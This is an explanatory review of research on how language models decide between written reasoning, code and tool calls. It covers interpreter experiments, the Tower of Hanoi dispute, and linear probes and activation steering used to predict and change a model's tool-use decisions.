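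The weaker models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 got 100% because they wrote code for every multiplication. The pattern was similar in Game 24, where GPT-4o answered every puzzle in text and solved 18%, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 used code and solved 62% and 92%. Chen and colleagues call this inverse scaling, meaning that performance falls as models get larger, and suggest that the larger model was overconfident in its own reasoning.

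The effect is real, but it appeared on only one task. With Code Interpreter, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 on all of the other 12. GPT-3.5's perfect score in multiplication also doesn't show that it knew its limits, since a model that always writes code for multiplication needs no judgement. These models are also old now. Mohsenvand's tests showed that strong models multiply 20-digit numbers without help, so any middle range that still gives them trouble must involve much longer numbers.

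### Programs that only restate a guess

A model that uses code too little can be told to use more. Chen and colleagues added the sentence "Use code to answer the following question" to the prompt, and the models nearly always complied. The table shows the percentage of Game 24 puzzles that each model solved under five conditions. In the second row, the model had no interpreter, and the researchers ran its program once. In the last row, they added the long standard instructions from AutoGen, a framework for building agents. These instructions explain when to write code and how to respond to errors.

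| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer in text | 23 | 16 | 4 |
| Told to answer in code, one attempt | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Code Interpreter, free choice | 18 | 62 | 92 |
| Code Interpreter, told to use code | 63 | 83 | 6 |
| AutoGen instructions | 88 | 13 | 91 |

The most striking change is GPT-3.5's fall from 92% to 6%. It wrote a program for every puzzle in both conditions, so the whole difference lies in what the programs did. Its successful programs ran through the possible orders and operators, evaluated each expression and returned one that came to 24. When the prompt demanded code, GPT-3.5 tended to look for the answer in text first. For 1, 3, 4 and 6 it tried a few combinations, settled on (6 − 1) × (4 − 3) and stated that this equals 24. It then wrote a program that does no more than this line:

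`print((6 - 1) * (4 - 3))`

The program runs without an error and prints 5, but it contains no search. The model had already chosen a guess, and the code could only evaluate it.

GPT-4o-mini did something similar with 1, 4, 6 and 12, even with an interpreter that returned each result. It proposed an expression, ran it and, when the result was not 24, proposed another, such as (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, which makes 25. A search would have found 12 × 6 ÷ (4 − 1). In Nelson and Narens's terms, the monitoring worked, because the interpreter did it for the model, but the regulation was poor, because the model kept guessing instead of switching to a search.

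The last row of the table shows that GPT-4o could write the search. With AutoGen's instructions, it solved 88% of the puzzles, all in code. GPT-4o-mini still solved only 13% with the same instructions, mostly because it went back to answering in text. So a low score in one condition isn't enough to conclude that a model lacks the skill. Even when a model writes a program, it may still have done the hard part itself.

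Something similar happens with tools for examining images. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) audited six models on five benchmarks and found that the models often called a tool but the evidence it returned had no effect on their answer. Most of the gain in accuracy came from a minority of well-judged calls. Counting calls would not show which ones were useful, just as it does not distinguish between GPT-3.5's two kinds of program.

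### Questions that look like code but are not

Written reasoning is sometimes the better choice. On one of the 14 tasks, which asks about dates, GPT-4o scored 88% in text and 64% in code. In one question, Jane quit her job on 20 March 2020, 176 days have passed, and the model must give the date one year before "today". In text, GPT-4o counted forward to 12 September 2020 and correctly answered 12 September 2019. When it had to use code, it wrote a program that correctly subtracted 365 days, but from the date on the computer's clock instead of from 12 September 2020.

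Planning tasks cause a different problem, which is that the program is hard to write. One task is to assign lifters to heavy boxes in as few steps as possible. GPT-4o's program for one instance went into an infinite loop, but its text answer was at least partly right. None of the six models had a single method that worked best on every task.

Chen and colleagues also had each model rate from 0 to 10 how confident it was of solving the task in code and in text, then use the method with the higher rating. This helped GPT-4o a little, but averaged over all six models it did worse than just asking the question. The clearest failures were on letter counting, where GPT-4o-mini chose text every time and got 51% right, and GPT-3.5 chose text every time and got 5% right. Both scored 100% when told to write code. The prompt told the models to start with text if the two ratings were close, which may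 account for some of these failures.

The model got its best average score by answering once in text and once in code, then reading both answers and writing a final one. This scored 79.5, against 73.9 for text alone and 77.2 for code alone, where 100 would mean matching the model's best result on every task. It also used more than three times as many tokens as text alone. Under the cost rule, that is a lot of extra computation to make up for not knowing which method to trust, though it may be worthwhile when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

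### A guide from outside

Two of the same researchers, Yongchao Chen and Chuchu Fan, then worked with others to improve this choice. In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, to guide GPT-4o. After each answer, the guide reviews the exchange so far and either accepts the answer or sends GPT-4o back with advice, such as to switch from text to code or to write a proper search. The guide uses two checkers. One is a short script that looks for loops, searches and permutations in the program and gives a low score to code that only restates a guess. The other has GPT-4o write and run a program to test its answer.

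On 37 tasks, GPT-4o's average score, measured relative to the best score on each task, rose from 53.3 without help to 86.4 with the guide. OpenAI's Code Interpreter reached 70.5, and the reasoning model o1, which worked in text, reached 82.7. In Game 24, GPT-4o went from 17% to 93%. The researchers had picked tasks that GPT-4o found hard, which left a lot of room for improvement, but the guide also raised the average from 34.5 to 81.3 on nine tasks it hadn't been trained on.

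The full system scored 86.4. A version that chose between text and code only once, at the start, scored 77.9, so much of the benefit came from looking at the result and trying again. Removing the script that spots text-like code lowered the full system's score to 77.3, so getting a model to write code was evidently less important than checking what it wrote and retrying.

CodeSteer is also evidence against treating good tool choice as a sign of self-knowledge. A much smaller model, with no access to GPT-4o's internals, chose between code and written reasoning for it, and GPT-4o itself was unchanged. The same guide, with no further training, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on five tasks from 29.1 to 92.0, so most of what the guide had learned was probably about tasks and not about any one model's limits. But its advice lowered Mistral Large's score on the eight queens puzzle (placing eight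 queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another) from 60% to 41%, and GPT-3.5's score on an ordering task from 25% to 9%. General advice about when to use code can help a lot, but it can fail when the model receiving it has different strengths.

### Learning to write, run and revise

In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) then trained the model that does the task, using open Qwen2.5 models and 144 reasoning and planning tasks, 37 of which they kept for testing. Before training, access to code did little to help the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters. It scored 44.1% on the test tasks when reasoning only in text, and 44.4% when given an interpreter and allowed to decide when to use it. On the other 107 tasks, the interpreter lowered its score from 40.8% to 35.9%.

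The researchers first trained the model on 6,500 worked examples from GPT-4o that mixed text and code, which raised its test score to 60.1%. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. A correct answer earned 1 point, with small adjustments for the format and for taking too many turns, but there was no reward for using code. The final score was 72.4%, slightly above GPT-4o with Code Interpreter at 70.9%.

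This second stage worked only after they changed the order of the problems. The method compares several answers to the same problem, so a problem that the model always solves, or never solves, teaches it nothing. Chen and colleagues had the model answer each problem 20 times, using four different mixtures of text and code, and ranked the problems by

Π = 4*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of correct answers. The score is 1 when the model is right half the time and 0 when it is always right or always wrong. Training on the high-scoring problems first raised the average gain from this stage from 3.4 to 9.3 percentage points. In other words, the useful problems were those near the model's own capability boundary, and the researchers had to find that boundary by running the model.

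The trained model also checked its work more often. In one example, where it had to rearrange stacks of blocks, its first program followed each line of moves as far as it could before trying the next, and hit the 60-second limit. The model then wrote that this search was inefficient and switched to A*, which follows the most promising moves first. The new program found a solution. Before answering, the model wrote a third program to confirm that every move was legal. When GPT-4o-mini made its string of guesses, it received the same kind of feedback but did not change its method.

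Accuracy improved, but the researchers did not test whether the model now used code when it needed to and not otherwise. The gain may therefore come from better programs as much as from better choices about when to write them. The problem can still occur in newer models, as Chen and colleagues show with an example of GPT-5 failing to use its interpreter.

### An agent that did not check its chess positions

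Coding agents, which write and run software over many steps, can still fail to think of a program when they need one. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked GPT-5.1 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to build a web application for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate available in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of valid code, including a board with draggable pieces, but they could not reliably complete the task from a single prompt, usually because the chess positions were invalid. In an application that Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) built, Black is in check on White's turn. This can't happen in a legal game, because Black would have had to get out of check on the previous move.

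The application had already imported chess libraries, and Claude Code could have used them to test each position with a few more lines of code. Instead, it kept producing positions without checking them. Mineault and colleagues see this as a failure of metacognition, because the agent did not identify its weak point, and of flexibility, because it stuck with a method that kept failing.

This case is only an anecdote. The number of attempts is not reported, the models are about a year old, and a footnote warns that developers may have fixed this particular fault. The diagnosis also combines two different failures. The agent failed to monitor its work if nothing had told it that its positions were invalid, but failed to regulate it if it had learned this and carried on as before. Still, the case extends what Chen and colleagues found with Game 24. Claude Code was already writing a program,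 so it had to decide which parts of the task to give to the program, and it kept the one part that it did badly.

Mineault and colleagues support their wider argument with data on long software tasks. They calculate the ratio between the task length, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time and the length it completes 50% of the time. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, the ratio would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are close to this. Every leading model from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos is near 0.2, and people are at 0.04, so people's success rates fall much more slowly as tasks get longer. Over the same period, the 50% length grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours. They infer that newer models make fewer errors per step but are no better than GPT-4 at recovering from them. This is suggestive at most, because the ratio also depends on how much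 tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a low ratio even if nobody recovers from mistakes.

### Listing the moves or writing the program

The best-known dispute over what models can do without code began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of steadily increasing difficulty. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

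The prompt asked for the complete list of moves, and the models had no tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly always right with five disks. From about eight disks on, the models' accuracy collapsed towards zero, and putting the algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models have fundamental limits in reasoning.

Critics replied that a sensible solver would write a program for the Tower of Hanoi instead of listing every move. The program needs only a few lines. To move *n* disks, it moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, with answers of under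 5,000 tokens. He also says he ran too few trials for a proper statistical test and that Claude Opus wrote most of the paper.

Lawsen also argued that models had stopped listing moves to save space, and cited one output that read "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." This may well explain some failures on large puzzles, but it doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the list for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle came at around move 40, so the models had neither run out of space nor stopped to save it. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise reports no cut-off answers in a repeat of the single-pass test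 with similar models.

So Apple's puzzles did lie beyond these models' capability boundary, which is when a model should use a program. Shojaee and colleagues answer that allowing tools would have defeated the purpose, and this is a fair defence of the experiment. Standard programs for the puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model that produces the Hanoi function may be reciting a beginner's exercise, which is weak evidence of reasoning. Similarly, a teacher who sets integrals to do by hand learns nothing about that skill from a student who uses software.

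Their next argument is less convincing because writing an algorithm and carrying it out are separate abilities. They ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at the steps in Apple's test but, according to Lawsen, wrote the program that performs them. Most programmers could write that program too, though few could list 32,767 moves without a mistake.

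Neither Apple nor Lawsen tested whether models can choose between a program and written reasoning. Apple's models had no interpreter, and Lawsen asked for a function. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025), a larger rerun, didn't test the choice either. Song and colleagues gave Apple's puzzles to pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models. In one condition, the prompt told the model to write Python, and an interpreter ran it. In another, the model outlined a program and then worked through it itself. A third provided a scratchpad that carried notes from one request to the next, so that the model could split up a long answer. With suitable tools, reasoning models consistently outperformed non-reasoning ones and solved River Crossing and Blocks World puzzles that they had previously failed. Some puzzles remained unsolved even with tools.

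Researchers also disagree about whether the models noticed that they were failing. As the puzzles approached the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues treat this as a limit on how reasoning scales. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that the models implicitly recognised that they could not finish and reduced their effort. Lawsen takes the shortened answers as a sign that models are somewhat aware of their output limits, though he adds that they may misjudge them. A falling token count fits all three accounts. If the models had recognised the problem, it would have been useful for them to say so or to offer a program instead of the list.

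Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, come closest to showing what it would look like for a model to recognise that it needs a program. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o on River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left together. Without tools, o4-mini failed on the harder versions and in some cases labelled solvable puzzles "logically impossible", attributing its own failure to the puzzle. With Python, both models solved versions with up to five pairs, mostly by writing a program that searched all possible crossings.

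With 20 pairs and a boat for four, that search was no longer feasible. GPT-4o implemented a shortcut in Python and returned an invalid list of crossings. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but the model ran a simulation of it, which failed, and then found a plan that worked. Khan and colleagues call this metacognitive self-correction. They describe individual conversations, so they can't say how often either model behaves this way. Also, o4-mini rejected its first plan because of a program's output. When it had only its own reasoning, it confidently concluded that the puzzle had no solution.

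## Signs of a needed tool in the model's internal state

When o4-mini declared a solvable puzzle impossible, its reply expressed no uncertainty, but the network's internal state may have contained some sign of it. As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. If the activations for tasks the model will fail differ from those for tasks it will solve, researchers can detect the difference before the model writes a word. They usually use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to identify a property from the activations.

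### How a linear probe works

To get labelled examples for a probe, Sun and colleagues had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools and labelled a task tool-necessary if the model failed it. They then ran each prompt through the network once and recorded the activations at the last token. A token's activations can reflect only the text up to that point, so those at the last token can reflect the whole task. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, this gave 2,048 numbers at each of 29 depths in the network, or 59,392 numbers per task.

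The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the task needs a tool:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Each *h* is an activation, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. If there are only two activations, 0.8 and 0.3, with weights of 2 and −1, and *b* is −0.5, then the total is 0.8 and *p* is 0.69. Training adjusts these weights, but not the language model itself, so that *p* is high for tasks the model failed and low for tasks it solved.

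A probe with 59,392 weights and only 900 training examples can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones. Sun and colleagues therefore penalised large weights during training and tested the probe on 2,250 tasks it had not seen. Probes are simple because a powerful classifier might compute a task's difficulty itself, whereas a weighted sum can only detect a property that the activations already represent fairly directly.

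### Two ways to score a probe

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a tool, so a high value doesn't guarantee good decisions at any particular threshold.

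The *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC, scores yes-or-no predictions. It is 1 if every prediction is right, 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the labels, and −1 if every prediction is wrong:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* and *TN* count the correct "tool" and "no tool" predictions, and *FP* and *FN* count the wrong ones. MCC is useful when one label is much more common than the other. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on only 14% of its arithmetic problems, so a classifier that always predicted "no tool" would be right 86% of the time, but its MCC would be 0. We can also score the model's own behaviour by treating each calculator call as a prediction that it needed the calculator. With 438 needed calls, 1,526 needless calls, 140 missed calls and 1,896 correct direct answers, Qwen3-8B has an MCC of 0.22.

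### What the probes found

For all six models, Sun and colleagues' probes predicted well whether the model needed a tool. The table gives the AUROC on all the test tasks and on the medium-difficulty tasks alone, as well as the AUROC of a probe trained on only 90 examples.

| Model | All tasks | Medium tasks | 90 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
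| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The signal isn't confined to one part of the network. Probes that used only the middle layer still scored between 0.84 and 0.92.

The Qwen3-4B probe was less accurate on real questions. Sun and colleagues applied it, without retraining, to six public sets of questions that a model might answer by searching the web, and its AUROC fell from 0.95 to between 0.67 and 0.80. New probes trained on each question set did only slightly better, averaging 0.77 against the original's 0.74, and on one set the new probe did worse. Need is therefore probably harder to detect on real questions than on tasks that researchers designed to be clearly easy or clearly hard, and the original probe's dependence on its benchmark seems to be a smaller problem.

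Cheng and colleagues found a similar contrast with their stricter ten-run labels. They trained separate probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. On arithmetic, MCC exceeded 0.4 across broad regions of the middle and late layers in most of the four models. On TruthfulQA it did so in far fewer places, mainly near the end of the question in the two Llama models. The pattern held for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, where 86% of the positions they tested reached 0.4 on arithmetic and 40% did on TruthfulQA. (With only about 245 test questions from TruthfulQA and hundreds of probes per model, a few will score well by luck, so the size of the region is better evidence than its highest value.)

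Cheng and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Longer arithmetic expressions are harder, so a problem's difficulty is visible in its text, while the wording of a factual question gives little hint of whether a model will answer it correctly.

### Using an internal signal to trigger calls

Before either of these studies, *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced MeCo, a system that uses activations to check a model's statement about whether it needs a tool.

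MeCo derives its probe from the model's activations under two contrasting instructions, not from the model's failures. It uses a commercial language model to write questions about tool use, with yes-or-no answers and short explanations. It then gives each example to the model being probed twice, once asking for strong metacognition and once for weak, and records the activations. The probe is the direction along which the two sets of activations differ most consistently, and projecting new activations onto it gives a score.

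In use, the model first states whether it needs a tool, and MeCo reads the score at the word "Yes" or "No". Scores tended to be higher for correct "Yes" answers than for incorrect ones, and lower for correct "No" answers than for incorrect ones. MeCo therefore uses a separate threshold for each word, fitted on labelled examples, to decide when to trust the answer.

On Metatool, a benchmark of 1,040 requests, MeCo, which uses the model's activations, raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B's decisions from 58.3% to 74.0% when the prompt contained no examples or advice. With examples and advice, accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 65.0%. A simpler method, which ignores activations and applies a threshold to the probability of the word "Yes", reached 62.7% without examples and advice and 63.5% with them. MeCo's advantage over the simpler method was sometimes small. On a test of when to look up information,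 Llama-3-8B scored 76% with MeCo, 75% with the simpler method and 63% with neither.

Activations can help correct a model's answers about whether it needs a tool, but MeCo is weak evidence that a model represents its own limits. MeCo's probe was trained to tell two instructions apart, without any data on whether the model could do a task. The benchmark labels were also the same for every model, so MeCo could improve its score just by better recognising the kinds of request that usually need a tool.

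### Does the probe detect the model's limits or a hard question?

Sun and colleagues conclude that "models already know when tools are needed", but a probe's score cannot establish this. One of their easy tasks is 20 + 20, and one of their hard tasks is to multiply 39,006,255,142 by 342,002,902,703 and subtract 702,386,298. A program that counted digits could tell these apart without any information about a model. The labels come from each model's own failures, but nearly all the models fail at numbers this large, so a probe can match the labels by detecting hard questions.

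The benchmark's division into easy, medium and hard tasks explains only part of the probes' scores. Ranking tasks by level alone would give an estimated AUROC of about 0.69 to 0.78, based on how often each model solved the tasks at each level without tools. The probes scored 0.89 to 0.96, and they also did well within the medium level. But tasks at the same level can look very different. Two of the medium tasks are to give the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas and to compute the SHA-1 hash of "machine learning", and a person who had never seen a model's results could guess which one it would fail.

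As a control, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe on Qwen3-4B only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, then used each probe to steer the model towards calling a tool or answering directly. At one threshold, the probe trained on the model's failures gave 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 calls per task, and the difficulty probe gave 82.2% with 0.469. At other thresholds, neither probe had both higher accuracy and fewer calls. The difficulty probe also had fewer training examples (600 instead of 900) and none of medium difficulty, which could explain a gap of this size. Sun and colleagues say the control does not rule out surface cues.

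They also tested whether the probe works on new kinds of task by training it on three of the five environments in a category and testing it on all five. It performed about as well as a probe trained on all five. However, three of the five test environments had been used in training, and long numbers or invented names can look difficult in a new environment too.

Probes seem to respond to what a request means, and not only to its keywords. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to classify what kind of outside help a request calls for, such as retrieving information or changing something in the world. They then tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. One said that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asked how many cables it lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. The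 probes scored 20 to 24 percentage points higher than the best classifier based on words or on a separate model's summary of the sentence. But the labels describe the request and are the same for every model, so this is evidence of comprehension rather than self-knowledge.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on a model's activations predicted how hard students find a problem better than how often the model itself would solve it. They used problems from a school mathematics competition for which they had both difficulty ratings, based on students' results, and each model's success rate. They trained one set of probes to predict the ratings and another to predict the success rates, and scored both by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order. The probes reached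 0.83 to 0.87 for the ratings and 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rates.

Noise may explain part of that gap. GPT-OSS-20B's success rates came from only five attempts per problem, while the human ratings drew on large numbers of students. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) found a similar gap between human ratings and difficulty scores derived from language models' results, and also suggested noise as a possible cause.

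Still, the probes captured some information specific to language models. On the same competition problems, probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. Probes also beat classifiers based on question length or word frequencies in most of Lugoloobi and colleagues' other tests. But for the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length predicted success on mathematics problems better than the linear probe did, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.68.

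The signal also weakened when a model reasoned for longer. As GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, its success rate on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The probe reads the network before the reasoning starts, so it may have done worse because success depended more on what happened during the reasoning. A more flexible classifier reached 0.76, so some of the signal was still there but harder for a linear probe to read. Current leading models usually reason at length, so results from small models that answer immediately may overstate how well a probe would work on the leading ones.

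### Predicting one model's failures from another

A better test is to train a probe on one model's activations to predict a different model's failures. For example, the probe could use Gemma's activations on a set of questions to predict which ones Llama got wrong. If Gemma's activations predict Llama's failures as well as Llama's own do, the signal is probably about the questions. If Llama's own activations do better, they contain information about Llama that Gemma's lack.

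*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. It also includes a model built to represent text as numbers rather than to answer questions. All the probes used the activations at the end of the question, before any answer.

On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's. Gemma's activations usually predicted which factual questions Qwen and Llama would get wrong at least as well as those models' own activations did. This fits earlier work that Ashuach and colleagues discuss, including a 2025 paper in which Seo, Lee and Yeo traced much of the accuracy of such probes to superficial patterns in the questions.

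But the full test sets could hide a real difference. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a signal that predicts Gemma's success will usually predict Llama's too, even if it is specifically about Gemma. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but scored them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

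On these questions, the model's own activations did better in all nine factual comparisons (three models on three question sets) but had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage emerged about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, which is consistent with a signal that arises as the model tries to recall a fact. This explanation is plausible because whether a model has learned a fact depends on its training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself.

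The advantage on factual questions is small. When Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen3-32B, it ranged from zero to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. Guessing gets an AUROC of 0.5, and their figures imply that a model's own activations reached only about 0.53 to 0.61 on the disputed questions, even at the best layer. A model that relied on that signal alone to decide when to use a tool would make many mistakes.

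The test also puts the outside model at a disadvantage. If Gemma's activations contain a signal of Gemma's own success, that signal helps predict Llama's results when the two models agree but favors the wrong prediction whenever they disagree. This can happen only if Gemma's activations contain information specific to Gemma, so the result still supports the existence of some model-specific information, but the size of the advantage is hard to interpret.

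Probes of tool necessity gave their clearest results on arithmetic, but Ashuach and colleagues found no sign that a model's activations contain special information about its own limits in mathematics. The probes did worse on factual questions, where there is some evidence of such information. A high score for predicting when a model needs a calculator may therefore mostly reflect how hard the sum looks, while a lower score on facts may reflect more self-knowledge. This is an inference across different tasks, since competition problems are not bare sums, and neither Sun and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues compared models in this way.

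A probe that recognises hard sums can help a developer reduce wasted tool calls, even if another model's activations would work just as well. But the source of the signal matters for the claim that the model knows its own limits.

Comparing two answers to the same question also removes the effect of difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison in models that run the same layers several times. Across different questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as activations did. But when the question was the same, activations still helped predict which of the two answers was correct, even before either had been stated. This signal could prompt the model to stop and call a tool, though it would come too late for a decision made before the model starts to answer.

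### When the model is wrong about its own answer

Even a signal specific to one model may reflect whether the model judges its answer correct, not whether the answer is correct. The two usually agree, so a probe trained on correctness could be detecting either. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates them by looking at cases where they conflict. For example, a model might say that 14 × 14 is 197 and then judge that answer correct, or give the right answer and reject it.

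Lu tested four models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and on questions about film actors. For each question, Lu kept one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, then asked the model whether it believed each answer. Lu then trained simple probes on correctness in one subject and tested them in the other. A probe that detects correctness should score right answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed, but the probes scored the endorsed wrong answers higher in all eight comparisons.

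Lu measured activations at the end of an answer and chose questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the result may not apply to probes used before the model answers. If it does, a probe for tool necessity would partly detect the model's confidence. That would be closer to self-assessment than detecting long numbers, but the probe would tend to miss cases where the model is confident and wrong, which is when the model most needs a tool.

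## Why a detected need does not always lead to a tool call

Even if a probe partly detects confidence, it can predict a model's need for a tool better than the model's own calls do. Cheng and colleagues built a probe for Qwen3-8B that was wrong about need on 9% of arithmetic problems held out of training, while the model's use of the calculator did not match its need on 42%. They conclude that models often detect a need but fail to act on it, and call this a *knowing-doing gap*. If they are right, improving a model's self-assessment would not be enough to improve its tool use, because many of the errors occur when the model turns that assessment into a call.

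### Two stages and two probes

Cheng and colleagues split a tool decision into two stages. The first goes from the model's actual need, measured by the ten-run test, to its internal recognition of that need. The second goes from recognition to action, which is either calling the tool or answering directly. Nobody can observe recognition in a model's output, so they use the necessity probe's prediction in its place. They also train a second probe on the same activations to predict whether the model will call the tool.

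This action probe works almost everywhere in the network. In Llama-3.1-70B, its MCC reached 0.4 at 99% of the positions tested on arithmetic and 90% on TruthfulQA.

The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations, and moving the activations that way raises the probe's score. Cheng and colleagues compare the necessity direction **w**ₙ with the action direction **w**ₐ by their cosine similarity:

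cos(**w**ₙ, **w**ₐ) = (**w**ₙ · **w**ₐ) / (|**w**ₙ| |**w**ₐ|).

The cosine between the two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the two Qwen models on arithmetic, the directions were fairly similar in parts of the middle layers. But they were close to perpendicular in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, where the network computes the first token of its reply. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine at the last token and last layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

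Cheng and colleagues then followed each question through the two stages for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They assigned an error to the first stage if the probe was wrong about the need and the model acted in line with the probe, and to the second if the probe was right and the model did the opposite. Most errors fell in the second stage for both models on both tasks. Many of these were not borderline cases, since the probe gave a probability close to 0 or 1.

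### How much of the gap comes from the method

The necessity probe is trained to match the true need, so the method assigns few errors to the first stage. If a model decided by coin toss whether to call a tool, half of its decisions would be wrong. A probe that is right about need 90% of the time would be right in 90% of those cases, so the method would assign 90% of the errors to the second stage. This would happen even if the probe had only learned to count digits and the model recognised nothing about its own limits.

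The figures for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic are close to this. If the probe used in the tracing was wrong on about 9.4% of problems, the first stage could account for at most 9.4 of the 41.6 percentage points of mismatch. At least 77% of the errors then had to fall in the second stage, whatever happened inside the model. On TruthfulQA, the probes were less accurate and the mismatch was smaller, so the method didn't force most errors into the second stage. The result there still depends on treating a trained classifier's prediction as the model's own belief.

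The angle between the probes is less informative than it seems. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe on whether a tool was needed and the other on whether the model called one, and these labels were only weakly related. Their counts give a Matthews correlation coefficient of −0.07 to 0.23 between need and calls across the four models and two tasks. Probes trained on nearly unrelated labels will often have nearly unrelated weights, so the angle may just reflect the mismatch it is meant to explain.

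Perpendicular directions can also carry nearly the same information. Suppose two activations always have almost the same value. A probe that reads only the first has weights (1, 0), and one that reads only the second has weights (0, 1). The cosine between them is 0, but the probes give almost identical scores. Noise also pushes the cosine towards 0, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, and Cheng and colleagues had only about 2,800 arithmetic problems to train it on. Noise can't explain why the directions were more alike in the middle layers, but it makes a value near 0 weak evidence that recognition and action are disconnected in the model.

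Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about recognition is correlational. They argue that changing the activations along the necessity direction would not be a meaningful test of recognition, because no output faithfully shows what a model has recognised. But it could still test the second stage, from recognition to tool call. If recognition normally influences calls, shifting the activations towards "necessary" should make the model call tools more often.

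### Changing the decision from inside

A causal test of the action direction used *activation steering*, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations while it runs. The test covered only wrong decisions, steering the model towards a call it had missed or away from a needless one. This removed 95% to 100% of the needless calls. It also produced 98% to 100% of the missed calls, except for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, where it produced 66%.

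Steering along the direction affects whether the model calls a tool. But the researchers already knew which decisions were wrong and chose which way to steer each one. The same steering would presumably turn right decisions into wrong ones, so the high success rates don't show whether the model had recognised its need.

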